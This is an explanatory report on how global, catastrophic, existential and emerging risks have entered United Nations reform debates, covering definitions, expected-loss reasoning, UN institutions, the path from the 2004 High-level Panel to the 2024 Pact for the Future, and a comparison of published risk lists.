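# Emerging and catastrophic risks on the United Nations reform agenda

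## What counts as a global, catastrophic or emerging risk?

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 member states, founded in 1945 mainly to prevent another world war. Since 2020 its members and its Secretary-General, the official who heads its staff, have been working on plans to reform it. Part of those plans concerns dangers so large or so new that existing institutions may be unable to handle them. The Secretary-General wrote of "major risks" in 2021, and an advisory board he had appointed preferred "current and emerging transnational risks" in 2023. Writers on the subject rely on four overlapping terms, which they define in different ways: global risk, global catastrophic risk, existential risk and emerging risk.

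### Four overlapping terms

Global risk is the broadest of the three terms. The UN has no official definition, so its first Global Risk Report (United Nations, 2024), a survey of opinion about 28 such risks, uses a working definition of a global risk as an event or lasting condition that would seriously harm "a large portion of humanity and the planet". The website of the *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (United Nations, 2024) replaces "the planet" with "ecosystems". Neither version specifies how large the portion must be. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) has a similar definition, but it covers harm to a significant share of world GDP, population or natural resources, so a purely economic loss qualifies. The UN's list also includes debt crises and economic stagnation, so a risk can count as global under either definition without causing deaths.

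Global catastrophic risk covers the worst outcomes within that wide field. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024) trace the term's prominence to a 2008 book and say it commonly refers to the death of a significant fraction of all humans, or a comparable worldwide loss of well-being. Authors disagree about the fraction, and some give no number. For example, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed such risks for the US government after Congress passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. They write only of incidents that would significantly harm or set back civilisation.

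The most common threshold for a global catastrophic risk is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) uses it, and the British campaigning charity UNA-UK adds "or a comparable amount of damage". *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*, from the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, also counts people who are seriously harmed towards the 10 per cent, which makes the threshold much easier to meet. The foundation doubts that a precise cut-off means much.

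*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter threshold, requiring both the loss of a quarter of humanity, or about two billion people, and severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades. A loss of 10 per cent falls into a lesser category, "global decimation risk". Kemp, Xu and colleagues draw this distinction because humanity has lost about a tenth of its population before but never a quarter, though they concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary and meant as rules of thumb. The quarter threshold also appears in a policy brief for the G20 group of large economies from T20 Brasil, the network of research institutes that advised the group under Brazil's presidency.

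The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). That falls short of both the 10 and 25 per cent thresholds but easily passes an older one of ten million deaths. One team of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would kill over two billion people, almost exactly a quarter of humanity, mostly through famine after smoke dimmed the sun. Another team expects much less soot and milder effects. With estimates this far apart, the choice between 10 and 25 per cent matters less for planning than for consistent terminology.

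An existential risk, in the definition that ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a threat of premature extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Because the destruction must be permanent, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify, on the account of Jehn and colleagues, even if it killed comparatively few people, while a war that killed two billion might not if the survivors rebuilt. "Potential" is harder to define than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". Kemp and colleagues do not use the term "existential risk" in their own research because applying it means first agreeing on what humanity's long-term future ought to be.

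An emerging risk is a new risk, or a familiar one that has changed so much that existing rules and institutions no longer fit it. The term describes the state of the rules, not the number of deaths the risk could cause. A clear example is mirror bacteria, which would be synthetic microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because they would probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

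| Event | Global | Catastrophic at 10% | Catastrophic at 25% | Existential | Emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread debt crisis | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Influenza on the scale of 1918 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| India–Pakistan nuclear war, higher estimate | Yes | Yes | Borderline | Unlikely | No |
| Impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Release of mirror bacteria | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

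### Why rare events can dominate planning

Several of these events are low-probability, high-impact risks, meaning they are unlikely in any one year but harmful enough to matter for planning. The usual argument for paying attention to them is based on expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

Suppose one kind of disaster happens every year and kills 100,000 people, while another has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill 800 million. The second has an expected loss of 0.001 × 800 million, or 800,000 lives a year, which is eight times that of the first. Yet most officials would never see it happen during their careers, and a budget based on recent experience would allocate nothing to it.

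Small yearly chances also accumulate. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 0.999. The chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 0.905. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is the remainder:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 per cent.

Halving the yearly chance lowers the chance over the century to about 4.9 per cent. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither assumption suits a danger like war, where the chance rises and falls with politics.

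Cotton-Barratt and colleagues took the 0.1 per cent figure from the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, and applied it to human extinction. The economists behind the Stern Review had assumed this figure in order to decide how much weight to give future generations. Cook (2016), in *What is the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years?*, recounts that a mathematician criticised the calculation within days and that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had to add "nuance and context". The multiplication is correct, but nobody had established the 0.1 per cent figure used in it.

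From the long survival of the genus *Homo*, researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites put the chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 over a century. A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent is 870 times that limit, so nearly all of it would have to come from human activity, through weapons and technologies that have existed for less than a century and have no comparable track record. The limit for natural causes may be too low today, because people now depend on power grids and world trade, and a shock that early humans survived might do more damage.

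### What the arithmetic leaves out

Calculating expected loss requires a probability, and experts may not be able to defend one for the largest risks. Kemp and colleagues call this condition deep uncertainty. People know neither the odds of the different outcomes nor the full chain of causes behind them, and perhaps not even the range of possible outcomes. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, for example, that two specialists judged the chance of engineered disease wiping out humanity "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord put it at as much as one in 30 over the coming century. Multiplying either judgement by eight billion lives would give a figure that looks exact but still rests on a disputed probability.

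One response is to set probabilities aside and use the minimax rule, which Kemp and colleagues recommend for areas of high uncertainty. Under this rule, a planner picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This keeps a government from ignoring a danger merely because nobody can estimate its probability. However, a far-fetched scenario can determine the choice if it is bad enough, so somebody still has to decide which worst cases are plausible enough to count.

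The other omission is recovery. In the arithmetic, one disaster that kills 800 million people equals a hundred disasters that kill eight million each. But after each smaller disaster the rest of the world can send help, rebuild and learn, whereas the single large one may destroy the food systems and governments that recovery depends on. Kemp and colleagues add the idea of latent risk, a weakness that does no harm until something else goes wrong. For example, a warmer climate that societies could cope with in ordinary times might prevent them from recovering after a nuclear war. Recovery from extinction is impossible, and the size of the loss then depends on whether one counts the people who would otherwise have lived later, an ethical question that diplomats are unlikely to settle.

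### Identification, reduction and mitigation

Preparedness is easier to examine than probability. The United Nations divided preparedness into three abilities for its risk survey and asked respondents to score international institutions on each, from 1 to 7. Identification means noticing a risk before it becomes a significant threat. Reduction means making the event less likely. Mitigation means limiting the damage if the event happens and ensuring a timely recovery.

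The division fits the way expected loss is calculated. Reduction lowers the probability, mitigation lowers the harm, and identification provides whatever is known about either. The division also shows differences that the overall scores hide. Respondents gave weapons of mass destruction and a new pandemic the same overall score of 4.2, but they rated identification at 4.8 and mitigation at only 3.8 for the weapons, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for the pandemic. These scores are opinions about institutions, whose actual record may differ.

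The same questions apply to each threat in that record. Who is watching for it, and would a warning come in time for anyone to act? Which treaty, rule or technology makes it less likely? If it happened anyway, who would feed and treat the survivors? Extinction would leave no survivors, so protection against it depends entirely on warning and prevention.

### Who can do what at the United Nations

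No single part of the UN is responsible for all three tasks. The General Assembly comes closest to a parliament. Every member state has one vote, and the Assembly may discuss almost any subject. Its resolutions are recommendations that governments may ignore, but they bind the UN's own staff. The Assembly also controls the UN's regular budget.

The Security Council has fifteen members and is the only body that can compel states to act. All UN member states must carry out its decisions on international peace and security, including sanctions and the use of force. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The veto matters for catastrophic risk because all five have nuclear weapons and together own most of the world's warheads, and the Council cannot compel them to act.

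The Secretary-General can draw attention to a risk and direct UN staff, but cannot give orders to governments. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Secretary-General bring any threat to peace before the Security Council. Beyond that, the Secretary-General can publish reports, appoint advisers and call meetings. The commitments that António Guterres made in the Global Risk Report reflect these limits. The United Nations lists a task team on false information, internal procedures for complex global shocks (crises that hit many countries and sectors at once) and a second risk report by December 2026. A Secretary-General can have staff do all of these without asking any state to change its conduct.

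Much of the technical work happens outside these three organs. Specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization have their own member states, governing assemblies and budgets, and the General Assembly cannot give them orders. Treaties create further bodies, often a regular conference of member states with a small secretariat, as the 1992 UN climate convention does. Each treaty covers its own subject and binds only the states that join it. T20 Brasil calls the resulting arrangement "fragmented and inadequate", and points out that even the many agreements on climate change have no specific provisions for unlikely but catastrophic events such as crossing tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change in the climate feeds on itself.

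### How a subject reaches the agenda

A new subject often reaches the UN's agenda through a report, in which the Secretary-General or a panel of experts describes a problem and proposes a remedy that member states are not obliged to adopt. Member states may then take up the idea in a General Assembly resolution, which they can use to request more study, open negotiations or call a summit. At a summit, heads of state and government usually adopt a text that their diplomats have already negotiated. Because the diplomats aim for consensus, the most reluctant governments have a lot of influence over the wording.

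Political approval is not enough to put anyone to work on a subject. An office also needs money and a mandate, which is a task that member states have formally assigned. Before a General Assembly committee can recommend a resolution that involves spending, the Secretary-General must estimate the cost, and the Assembly's budget committee then examines the estimate. Some offices depend instead on voluntary contributions from governments, which can stop at any time. A subject may therefore appear in reports and summit declarations for years without any official assigned to work on it.

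The Global Risk Report faced comparatively few obstacles, since it needed no treaty and governments only had to answer a questionnaire. Guterres proposed it in *Our Common Agenda*, his reform report of September 2021. The United Nations settled the list of 28 risks in consultations that ended in February 2024 and ran the survey from February to May, almost three years after the proposal.

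## How did emerging risks become part of UN reform?

In the main UN reform documents since 2004, the nearest equivalents to a heading on "emerging risks" are "threats" in 2004, "major risks" in 2021 and "current and emerging transnational risks" in 2023. The agreement that governments adopted in 2024 has no chapter on risk under any name. The topics covered also changed, and nuclear weapons, climate change and organised crime each fall under the heading in one document and outside it in another. Experts and Secretaries-General wrote nearly all the explicit passages about catastrophe, and governments kept only a little of this material in the texts they negotiated.

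### Six clusters of threats

In 2003, with UN members divided over the invasion of Iraq, Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked sixteen senior figures from around the world to assess the threats to international peace and security. This High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change reported a year later in the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004). The panel defined a threat to international security broadly, as anything that kills many people or worsens their prospects in life and also weakens states, on which the international system is built. It sorted such threats into six clusters:

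- economic and social threats, including poverty, infectious disease and environmental degradation
- conflict between states
- conflict within states, including civil war and genocide
- nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons
- terrorism
- transnational organised crime

These clusters group dangers by type, with almost no regard to scale. A civil war in one small country has the same standing as a nuclear war. A large asteroid impact would easily meet the panel's definition but fits none of the clusters. New technology has no cluster either, although Annan mentioned both the promise and the peril of biotechnology in his foreword. He asked governments to pay much closer attention to "biological security" and wanted them to rebuild public health systems as a defence against bioterrorism and "existing and emerging infectious diseases".

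The list was broad partly for political reasons. The panel expected some governments to deny that HIV/AIDS was a security threat, and others to deny that terrorism threatened everyone. It answered that "without mutual recognition of threats there can be no collective security". Poor countries would treat terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons as their problem, and rich countries would do the same for poverty and disease. Any later list that left out one side's main worries would face the same difficulty.

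In the United Nations' *Courage to fulfil our responsibilities*, Annan counted 101 recommendations from the panel. Governments acted on some of them, creating a Peacebuilding Commission to help countries recover from war. They did not agree to enlarge the Security Council, and the panel itself had split between two models for doing so.

### A campaign on catastrophic risk

The Together First campaign, a later reform effort, took global catastrophic risk as its starting point. Participants in a May 2018 forum hosted by the Global Challenges Foundation began the campaign, and UNA-UK coordinated it. A network of more than 100 experts, activists and business leaders launched it at the Paris Peace Forum that November. They planned to set up "risk commissions" of scientists, politicians and members of the public to decide which reforms were both desirable and feasible.

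Sam Daws, who had worked in Annan's office, wrote *How to save the world* (2019), the background study for the Together First campaign. He named five risks that could threaten humanity's existence: ecosystem collapse, climate change, pandemics together with drug-resistant infections, new and emerging technology, and weapons of mass destruction. He also allowed for "known unknown" threats that had not yet appeared.

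Daws argued that governments had already agreed on or commissioned plans for each of the five risks, and that progress had stalled because of conflicting interests, competing priorities and a shortage of money rather than a lack of ideas. A useful reform therefore need not name any risk, since it might do more good by removing a political obstacle. He warned that "big bang" reforms with no route to adoption would "stay on the shelf". One of his ten lessons was that new names for a problem can hide existing solutions and make them harder to promote.

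The campaign's final list followed this reasoning a long way. In UNA-UK's *Together First launches new report*, which dates from spring 2020, the stated purpose is still to find "concrete, feasible steps to mitigate global catastrophic risks". Yet only four of the ten proposals concern a particular danger:

- a ban on nuclear weapons
- a ban on "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control
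- a way to hold states accountable for breaching planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems remain stable
- an integrated approach to climate and security

UNA-UK placed only two of its eight proposals, both weapons bans, under the heading of existential risk. The other six called for a senior UN champion for civil society, a youth council, appointments on merit, a Security Council that "acts or gets out of the way", a stronger Peacebuilding Commission and changes to peacekeeping. The list, published as COVID-19 was spreading around the world, had no proposal on pandemics.

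Together First chose ideas that seemed close to a "tipping point", where a campaign could soon succeed. This favoured proposals such as a new UN post, which is easier to achieve than a disarmament treaty. But the link between such proposals and a lower risk of catastrophe was indirect and hard to test. A youth council, for example, would have to increase trust in the UN, that trust would have to lead to better decisions, and those decisions would have to make a nuclear war or a pandemic less likely. UNA-UK says that the UN's later consultations and *Our Common Agenda* reflected the campaign's priorities, but it is judging its own influence, and many other groups were asking for similar things.

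### "We will be prepared"

Governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary in September 2020 with the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the commemoration of the seventy-fifth anniversary of the United Nations* (2020), usually known as the UN75 Declaration. The short text consists mainly of twelve commitments. The first eleven cover poverty and development, the environment, peace, international law, women and girls, trust, digital cooperation, UN reform, finance, partnerships and young people, and the twelfth is "We will be prepared".

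Under this last commitment, governments admitted that COVID-19 had "caught us off guard". They called it a warning to prepare for "not only health-related crises but also other challenges and crises", but named none of the others. The rest is mostly about vaccines, medicines and health workers. The declaration does not use the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "nuclear", and its only reference to arms control is under the commitment on peace.

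The negotiators used a silence procedure to finish the text, which all 193 member states were to adopt. Under this procedure, a draft passes unless even one government objects before a deadline. According to IISD (2020), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, one member state raised concerns about the passage on the Paris Agreement on climate change. The negotiators then changed the passage to refer to "applicable State commitments", which left room for a country that had no commitments under the agreement.

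Near the end, governments asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to report back within a year with ideas for advancing "our common agenda" and dealing with "current and future challenges". This request mattered most for later work on risk. Governments had committed to very little on catastrophic risk, but the wording allowed Guterres to raise almost any subject.

### The consultation of 2021

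Guterres's office prepared its answer by consulting four groups: member states, prominent thinkers, people under 30, and organisations ranging from trade unions to city governments. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian research organisation, consulted the last group on an online platform, "We the Peoples", in April and May 2021. The institute's summary, the United Nations' *Accelerating Inclusive Global Cooperation* (2021), reports 523 proposals from 1,759 participants in 147 countries. Just over half of the participants took an active part.

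The organisers asked nine questions under four themes, "Our Future", "Our World", "Our Society" and "Our United Nations". Risk was not a separate theme, and most of the ideas about it came under "Our Future". The institute identified a proposed council for global resilience as the most far-reaching change within this theme, and a declaration on the rights of future generations as a first step towards it. Many participants also supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

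The institute and its partners invited the participants, mostly through large networks, and then chose which proposals to feature by judging how specific, practical and original they were, so the results are not a survey of world opinion. The consultation still presented Guterres's staff with two ideas that remained in the discussion for years. The institute's co-founder, Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, later joined the Advisory Board that took up the subject after Guterres did.

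### Major risks in *Our Common Agenda*

Guterres published his recommendations in the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021. Its fourth chapter proposes "a new global deal to deliver global public goods and address major risks". Global public goods are things that benefit all of humanity and that no state can manage alone, such as a stable climate. Guterres gave about fifteen pages to these goods and to shared resources like the oceans, and little more than one page to the section "Addressing major risks".

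He connected the two subjects by arguing that where countries fail to provide public goods, they suffer public "bads" instead. He wrote that some of these could be existential, because humanity gained the power to cause its own extinction when it invented nuclear weapons. Technology, climate change and diseases that pass from animals to people had since added to the danger of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks". His examples of possible crises included a biological attack, a cyberattack on essential infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster and scientific work that had "gone awry". The philosopher Toby Ord was one of his outside advisers.

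Guterres sometimes used the term "existential risk" loosely. Elsewhere in *Our Common Agenda*, he called the power to spread disinformation on a large scale an existential risk to humanity. False information can make a pandemic or a war worse, but it is not an existential risk by itself.

For major risks, Guterres proposed a regular Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report and an Emergency Platform for responding to complex global crises. In the UN survey's terms, the report would help with identification and the platform with mitigation. Neither would make a catastrophe less likely. He addressed prevention elsewhere in the document, through proposals on disarmament, climate, health and technology. For example, a planned Global Digital Compact would cover artificial intelligence.

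A further group of proposals concerned people not yet born:

- a Futures Lab, which would study long-term trends and catastrophic risks
- a Special Envoy for Future Generations
- a Declaration on Future Generations
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that had supervised territories on their way to independence and had been inactive since the last of them, Palau, became independent in 1994

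In the summary of *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres grouped major risks and future generations under one point about long-term thinking. They are different problems, since a pandemic next year would mostly harm people alive now. But pairing them provided a moral argument for addressing risk that governments found easy to accept in principle.

Guterres also announced a High-Level Advisory Board to develop the ideas and a Summit of the Future where governments would decide on them. The United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Announces Membership of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* lists seven areas in which *Our Common Agenda* had called for better governance: climate and sustainable development after 2030, the international financial system, peace, outer space, the digital world, major risks, and the interests of future generations. Major risks now had the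 same formal standing as peace or finance, at least as a summit topic.

### The Advisory Board's "Anticipatory Action"

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism had twelve members, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven. In April 2023 it published *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, which rearranged the seven areas as six "transformative shifts". Future generations became part of the first shift, on trust in international cooperation, and outer space no longer had its own heading. Major risks became Shift Six, "Anticipatory Action", subtitled "Strengthen Governance for Current and Emerging Transnational Risks".

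The new wording changed the test for inclusion. "Major" refers to a risk's size, "emerging" to its novelty, and "transnational" to its reach across borders. With "current" also added, almost any cross-border problem could qualify. The board chose its subjects by looking for "the most critical gaps in global governance" and made four recommendations.

The first concerns climate change as a cause of insecurity. The board wanted the summit to declare the "triple planetary crisis" of climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution a grave risk to global stability. It also wanted the Security Council and other UN bodies to discuss the subject more often, and the UN's peacebuilding work to take account of it. The board put most environmental matters, including a timetable for giving up fossil fuels, in Shift Two.

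On biological and health risks, the board proposed a council of heads of state to deal with pandemic threats, which would bring governments and institutions together without formal authority over them. An independent body would check whether countries kept their promises on preparedness. It would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. The board also called for worldwide standards for managing dangerous biological materials, and for regular scientific advice to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

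Its third recommendation, on emerging technologies, is mainly about AI. The board wrote that the unregulated growth of AI posed "massive – even existential – risks", and asked the summit to agree on a timeline for building common international standards. A fund could pay for research on the existential risks. The board suggested a deadline for the deadlocked negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons to produce draft rules. If the negotiators missed it, the General Assembly would take over. The board also asked states to consider a worldwide ban on launching nuclear weapons without human control.

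The fourth recommendation was for a global strategy against transnational organised crime. The board conceded that criminal networks "are not new", but argued that they adapt quickly to new technology and that the response to them had been national and disjointed. Organised crime does enormous harm, but nobody expects it to kill a tenth of humanity, so it belongs under gaps in governance rather than catastrophic risks.

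The board addressed nuclear weapons, which it described as "the most immediate existential risk to life on this planet", under Shift Five, on peace. It asked all nuclear-armed states to promise never to use such weapons first and suggested eliminating them by 2045. It also wanted a scientific commission on nuclear risks and an end to the rule that lets one country block the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's main forum for negotiating arms treaties.

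Nuclear weapons can reasonably be treated separately from emerging risks, because they are an old danger with their own treaties and inspectors. Yet the board itself objected to separating them from other threats, because isolation had allowed the major powers to present them as a special case. Under the board's own layout, a reader who consulted only the chapter on current and emerging risks would find proposals on smuggling and corruption but almost nothing on nuclear war. The four recommendations do not cover asteroids, giant eruptions or solar storms at all.

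### What governments adopted in 2024

Governments held the Summit of the Future in September 2024, a year later than Guterres had first proposed. Its main product was the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), a list of 56 actions in five chapters. The chapters cover sustainable development and its financing; international peace and security; science, technology and digital cooperation; youth and future generations; and the transformation of global governance. Some of the seven areas Guterres had named, including major risks, do not have a chapter.

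In the second paragraph of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, heads of state and government declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". An earlier draft had mentioned "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The negotiators kept both terms but removed "potentially", which made the sentence slightly stronger. They did not define either term or list the risks. A few paragraphs later they named poverty as "the greatest global challenge", which reflects the priorities of the developing countries that form a majority of the UN's members.

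The subjects that the Advisory Board had grouped under Shift Six ended up in several places.

| Subject | Advisory Board, 2023 | Pact for the Future, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Peace (Shift Five) | Peace and security |
| Climate change | Planet (Shift Two); security effects in Shift Six | Sustainable development |
| Biological weapons | Current and emerging risks (Shift Six) | Peace and security |
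| Artificial intelligence | Current and emerging risks (Shift Six) | Science and technology; military uses under peace and security |
| Organised crime | Current and emerging risks (Shift Six) | Peace and security |
| Future generations | Trust (Shift One) | Youth and future generations |
| Outer space | No shift of its own | Global governance |

The closest thing to a general promise on catastrophe is Action 54, on complex global shocks, in the Pact's last chapter. The Pact still uses "emerging" for technologies and in the phrase "new and emerging challenges and opportunities", but not in any chapter title. The Advisory Board had used "new and emerging risks" only in passing, in its chapter on peace. When "emerging risks" refers to a distinct field of UN reform, it is therefore shorthand for a subject that the official documents name in other ways.

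Dispersal does not mean that governments ignored these dangers. Diplomats who work on the biological weapons treaty may find a promise on those weapons more useful if it appears with other disarmament promises. But dispersal removed any place for questions that cut across subjects, such as how to compare a pandemic with a nuclear war, or who should look for a danger that no treaty covers yet.

### The Declaration on Future Generations

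Governments also adopted two annexes to the Pact, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. The declaration is the clearest case of a proposal that passed from the 2021 consultation through *Our Common Agenda* to an agreed text. It had a precedent in a 1997 declaration by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's members had warned that the existence of humankind was under threat, but their declaration had little visible effect.

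In the 2024 declaration, governments undertake to consider the interests of future people, use science and foresight in planning, and make their institutions better at anticipating risks. The participants in 2021 had asked for a declaration on the *rights* of future generations, which would have suggested legal claims, but governments left that word out of the title. They took note of Guterres's proposal for a special envoy but did not create the post. Like the Pact, the declaration is a political commitment that no court can enforce. Officials and campaigners can cite it when they ask a government to plan beyond the next election, but it does not oblige governments to spend money on preventing a catastrophe.

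### Were the commitments too weak?

Critics attacked the Pact within days. *With climate change now at our doors* (2024), an essay on the Club of Rome's website, calls the commitments "superficial". The Club is a network of scientists and former politicians known for its warnings about the limits of economic growth. The essay quotes the sentence on catastrophic and existential risks with approval, but argues that little follows from it because the Pact has few concrete targets, too little money and too much reliance on existing arrangements. It also criticizes governments for not acknowledging that humanity has already crossed six of the nine planetary boundaries.

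The essay is mainly about climate and nature, but governments' response to the Advisory Board's requests on nuclear weapons also supports the complaint. The board had asked for a date for abolishing the weapons and a promise not to use them first. Governments restated the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but agreed to neither request.

The essay did not blame the UN itself. It praised Guterres and said he was constrained because the organisation is the sum of its member states. The General Assembly had decided in 2022 that governments should agree on the Pact in advance by consensus, which gave any reluctant government a chance to weaken the text. When the final version came before the Assembly, its president told delegates that the documents "embody compromise on the part of all sides", according to the Assembly's official record.

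The events of that day complicate this defence. Russia's representative protested that negotiators had never reached the required consensus. UN News reported in *Pact for the Future* (2024) that Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and some other countries proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty. The UN General Assembly decided not to act on the amendment, then adopted the Pact without a vote. Consensus evidently did not give every government a veto. A large majority was willing to override a small group, which did not force a vote on the whole text.

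A majority could not have done the same on every subject. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is worthless unless nuclear-armed states make it. In 2017, supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons adopted it by a majority vote, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Voting can produce stronger wording, but it may lose the support of the governments whose conduct matters most. This argument is weaker for measures such as laboratory safety standards, where a group of willing countries could reduce the danger without waiting for everyone. The critics at the Club of Rome wanted such a coalition for the environment.

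Heads of state and government are to review the Pact's results at the beginning of the General Assembly's eighty-third session, in September 2028.

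## Which risks would the category cover?

Writers who list the largest risks to humanity agree on only a few of them. Five lists compiled since 2019 all include climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), and all cover biological weapons if broader headings such as "weapons of mass destruction" count. Whether any other risk belongs depends on the criterion for inclusion, and few of the compilers stated one.

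### Five lists compared

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism covered four subjects in its 2023 chapter on current and emerging risks, and the United Nations asked about 28 risks in its 2024 survey. Together First named five in 2019 and allowed for others that had not yet appeared. UNA-UK's *Together First Activist Summit*, a guide for supporters submitting reform ideas later that year, gives "unknown risks" its own heading and groups climate change with ecosystem collapse under another.

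The other two lists come from work for the Global Challenges Foundation. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024; first published in 2019) maps the treaties and organisations that deal with eight hazards. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers five risks.

| Risk | Advisory Board | United Nations | Together First | Rockström and colleagues | Rhodes and Kemp |
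|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | As a security problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Under new technology | Military uses only | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Under biorisks and weapons of mass destruction | Under weapons of mass destruction | Under weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
| Pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Only launches without human control | Under war and weapons of mass destruction | Under weapons of mass destruction | Under weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
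| Ecological collapse | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a driver of other risks |
| Asteroid impact | No | Under space-based events | No | Yes | Yes |
| Giant volcanic eruption | No | Under natural hazards | No | No | Yes |
| Solar geoengineering | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Organised crime | Yes | Under non-state actors | No | No | No |
| Solar storm | No | Under space-based events | No | No | No |
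| Economic crises | No | Yes, five kinds | No | No | No |
| Unknown risks | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Even where the lists share a name, it may refer to different dangers. The UN's entry on AI covers inequality, bias and misinformation as well as conflict. Rockström and colleagues deal only with AI in military decisions, while Rhodes and Kemp include cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and machines at least as intelligent as people.

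Nearly all the risks that appear on only one list are on the UN's. Only the UN lists economic risks, solar storms, disinformation and the mass movement of people. It also lists inequality as a risk, but Together First treats inequality only as a background condition, as do Rhodes and Kemp.

The Advisory Board's chapter omits natural hazards, most of the nuclear problem, and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space). The omission of geoengineering is the hardest to explain, because the board was looking for gaps in global governance and almost no rules govern it. The chapter also has no entry for unknown risks, although the board wanted institutions that could act "quickly and decisively in situations of uncertainty".

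Even a single publisher's list can change a great deal. Rhodes and Kemp took their categories from the Global Challenges Foundation's 2018 report, which had ten. The 2026 edition covers five and no longer has chapters on giant eruptions, geoengineering, unknown risks or pandemics, although COVID-19 had killed millions of people since the 2018 report. The foundation presents the five as some of the biggest risks of today, so leaving a risk out does not mean it considers that risk harmless.

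### How the United Nations chose its 28 risks

The United Nations described its method in more detail than the other compilers did. Its staff drew over 100 candidate risks from more than 40 well-known risk reports by governments, companies and civil society groups. They sorted these risks into five types: societal, technological, economic, environmental and political.

Researchers at the University of Denver's Pardee Center for International Futures then assessed each candidate. They defined the risk, reviewed the literature on its causes and outcomes, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050, and analysed its wider effects. To make the shortlist, a risk needed a "non-negligible probability" and a serious effect on both humanity and ecosystems. The process also included "red team" exercises, in which people deliberately look for faults in a piece of work.

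More than 20 specialists from across the UN reviewed the shortlist between December 2023 and February 2024. Members of the Secretary-General's Executive Committee, a group of the UN's most senior managers, had nominated many of the specialists. The Executive Committee and its Deputies Committee then approved the final list of 28 risks. Seven are political, six environmental, six societal, five economic and four technological. Governments later answered the survey, but they did not need to approve the list.

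A search that starts from well-known reports will probably miss a risk that only a few specialists have noticed. For example, biologists warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024, ten months after the list closed. The UN's entry on "biorisks" covers disease of natural, accidental or deliberate origin, which is broad enough to include mirror bacteria, but few respondents can have had them in mind.

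The 2050 horizon makes rare events less likely to qualify. Rhodes and Kemp put super-volcanic eruptions at about one in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one in several hundred thousand. Over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050, the chance of such an eruption is about 26 ÷ 17,000, or 0.15 per cent, and that of such an impact is around 0.01 per cent or less. The United Nations gave no figure for "negligible". If it had judged candidates by expected loss, a very low probability alone would not have excluded one.

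These rare events stayed on the list because they were grouped with more common ones. "Large-scale natural hazard risks" includes volcanic activity, earthquakes and changing weather conditions, and "space-based event" includes both asteroids and solar storms. Someone who rated natural hazards as likely may have been thinking of floods, so the combined score is almost no evidence of how people see a giant eruption.

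Using five groups helped keep the list broad and favored economic risks. A debt crisis can ruin millions of lives, but its effect on ecosystems is indirect at best, so the UN seems to have applied its own rule loosely. Review by specialists from UN offices probably favored subjects that already had a UN office working on them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the report's annex defines the 28 risks but does not name the candidates that were dropped.

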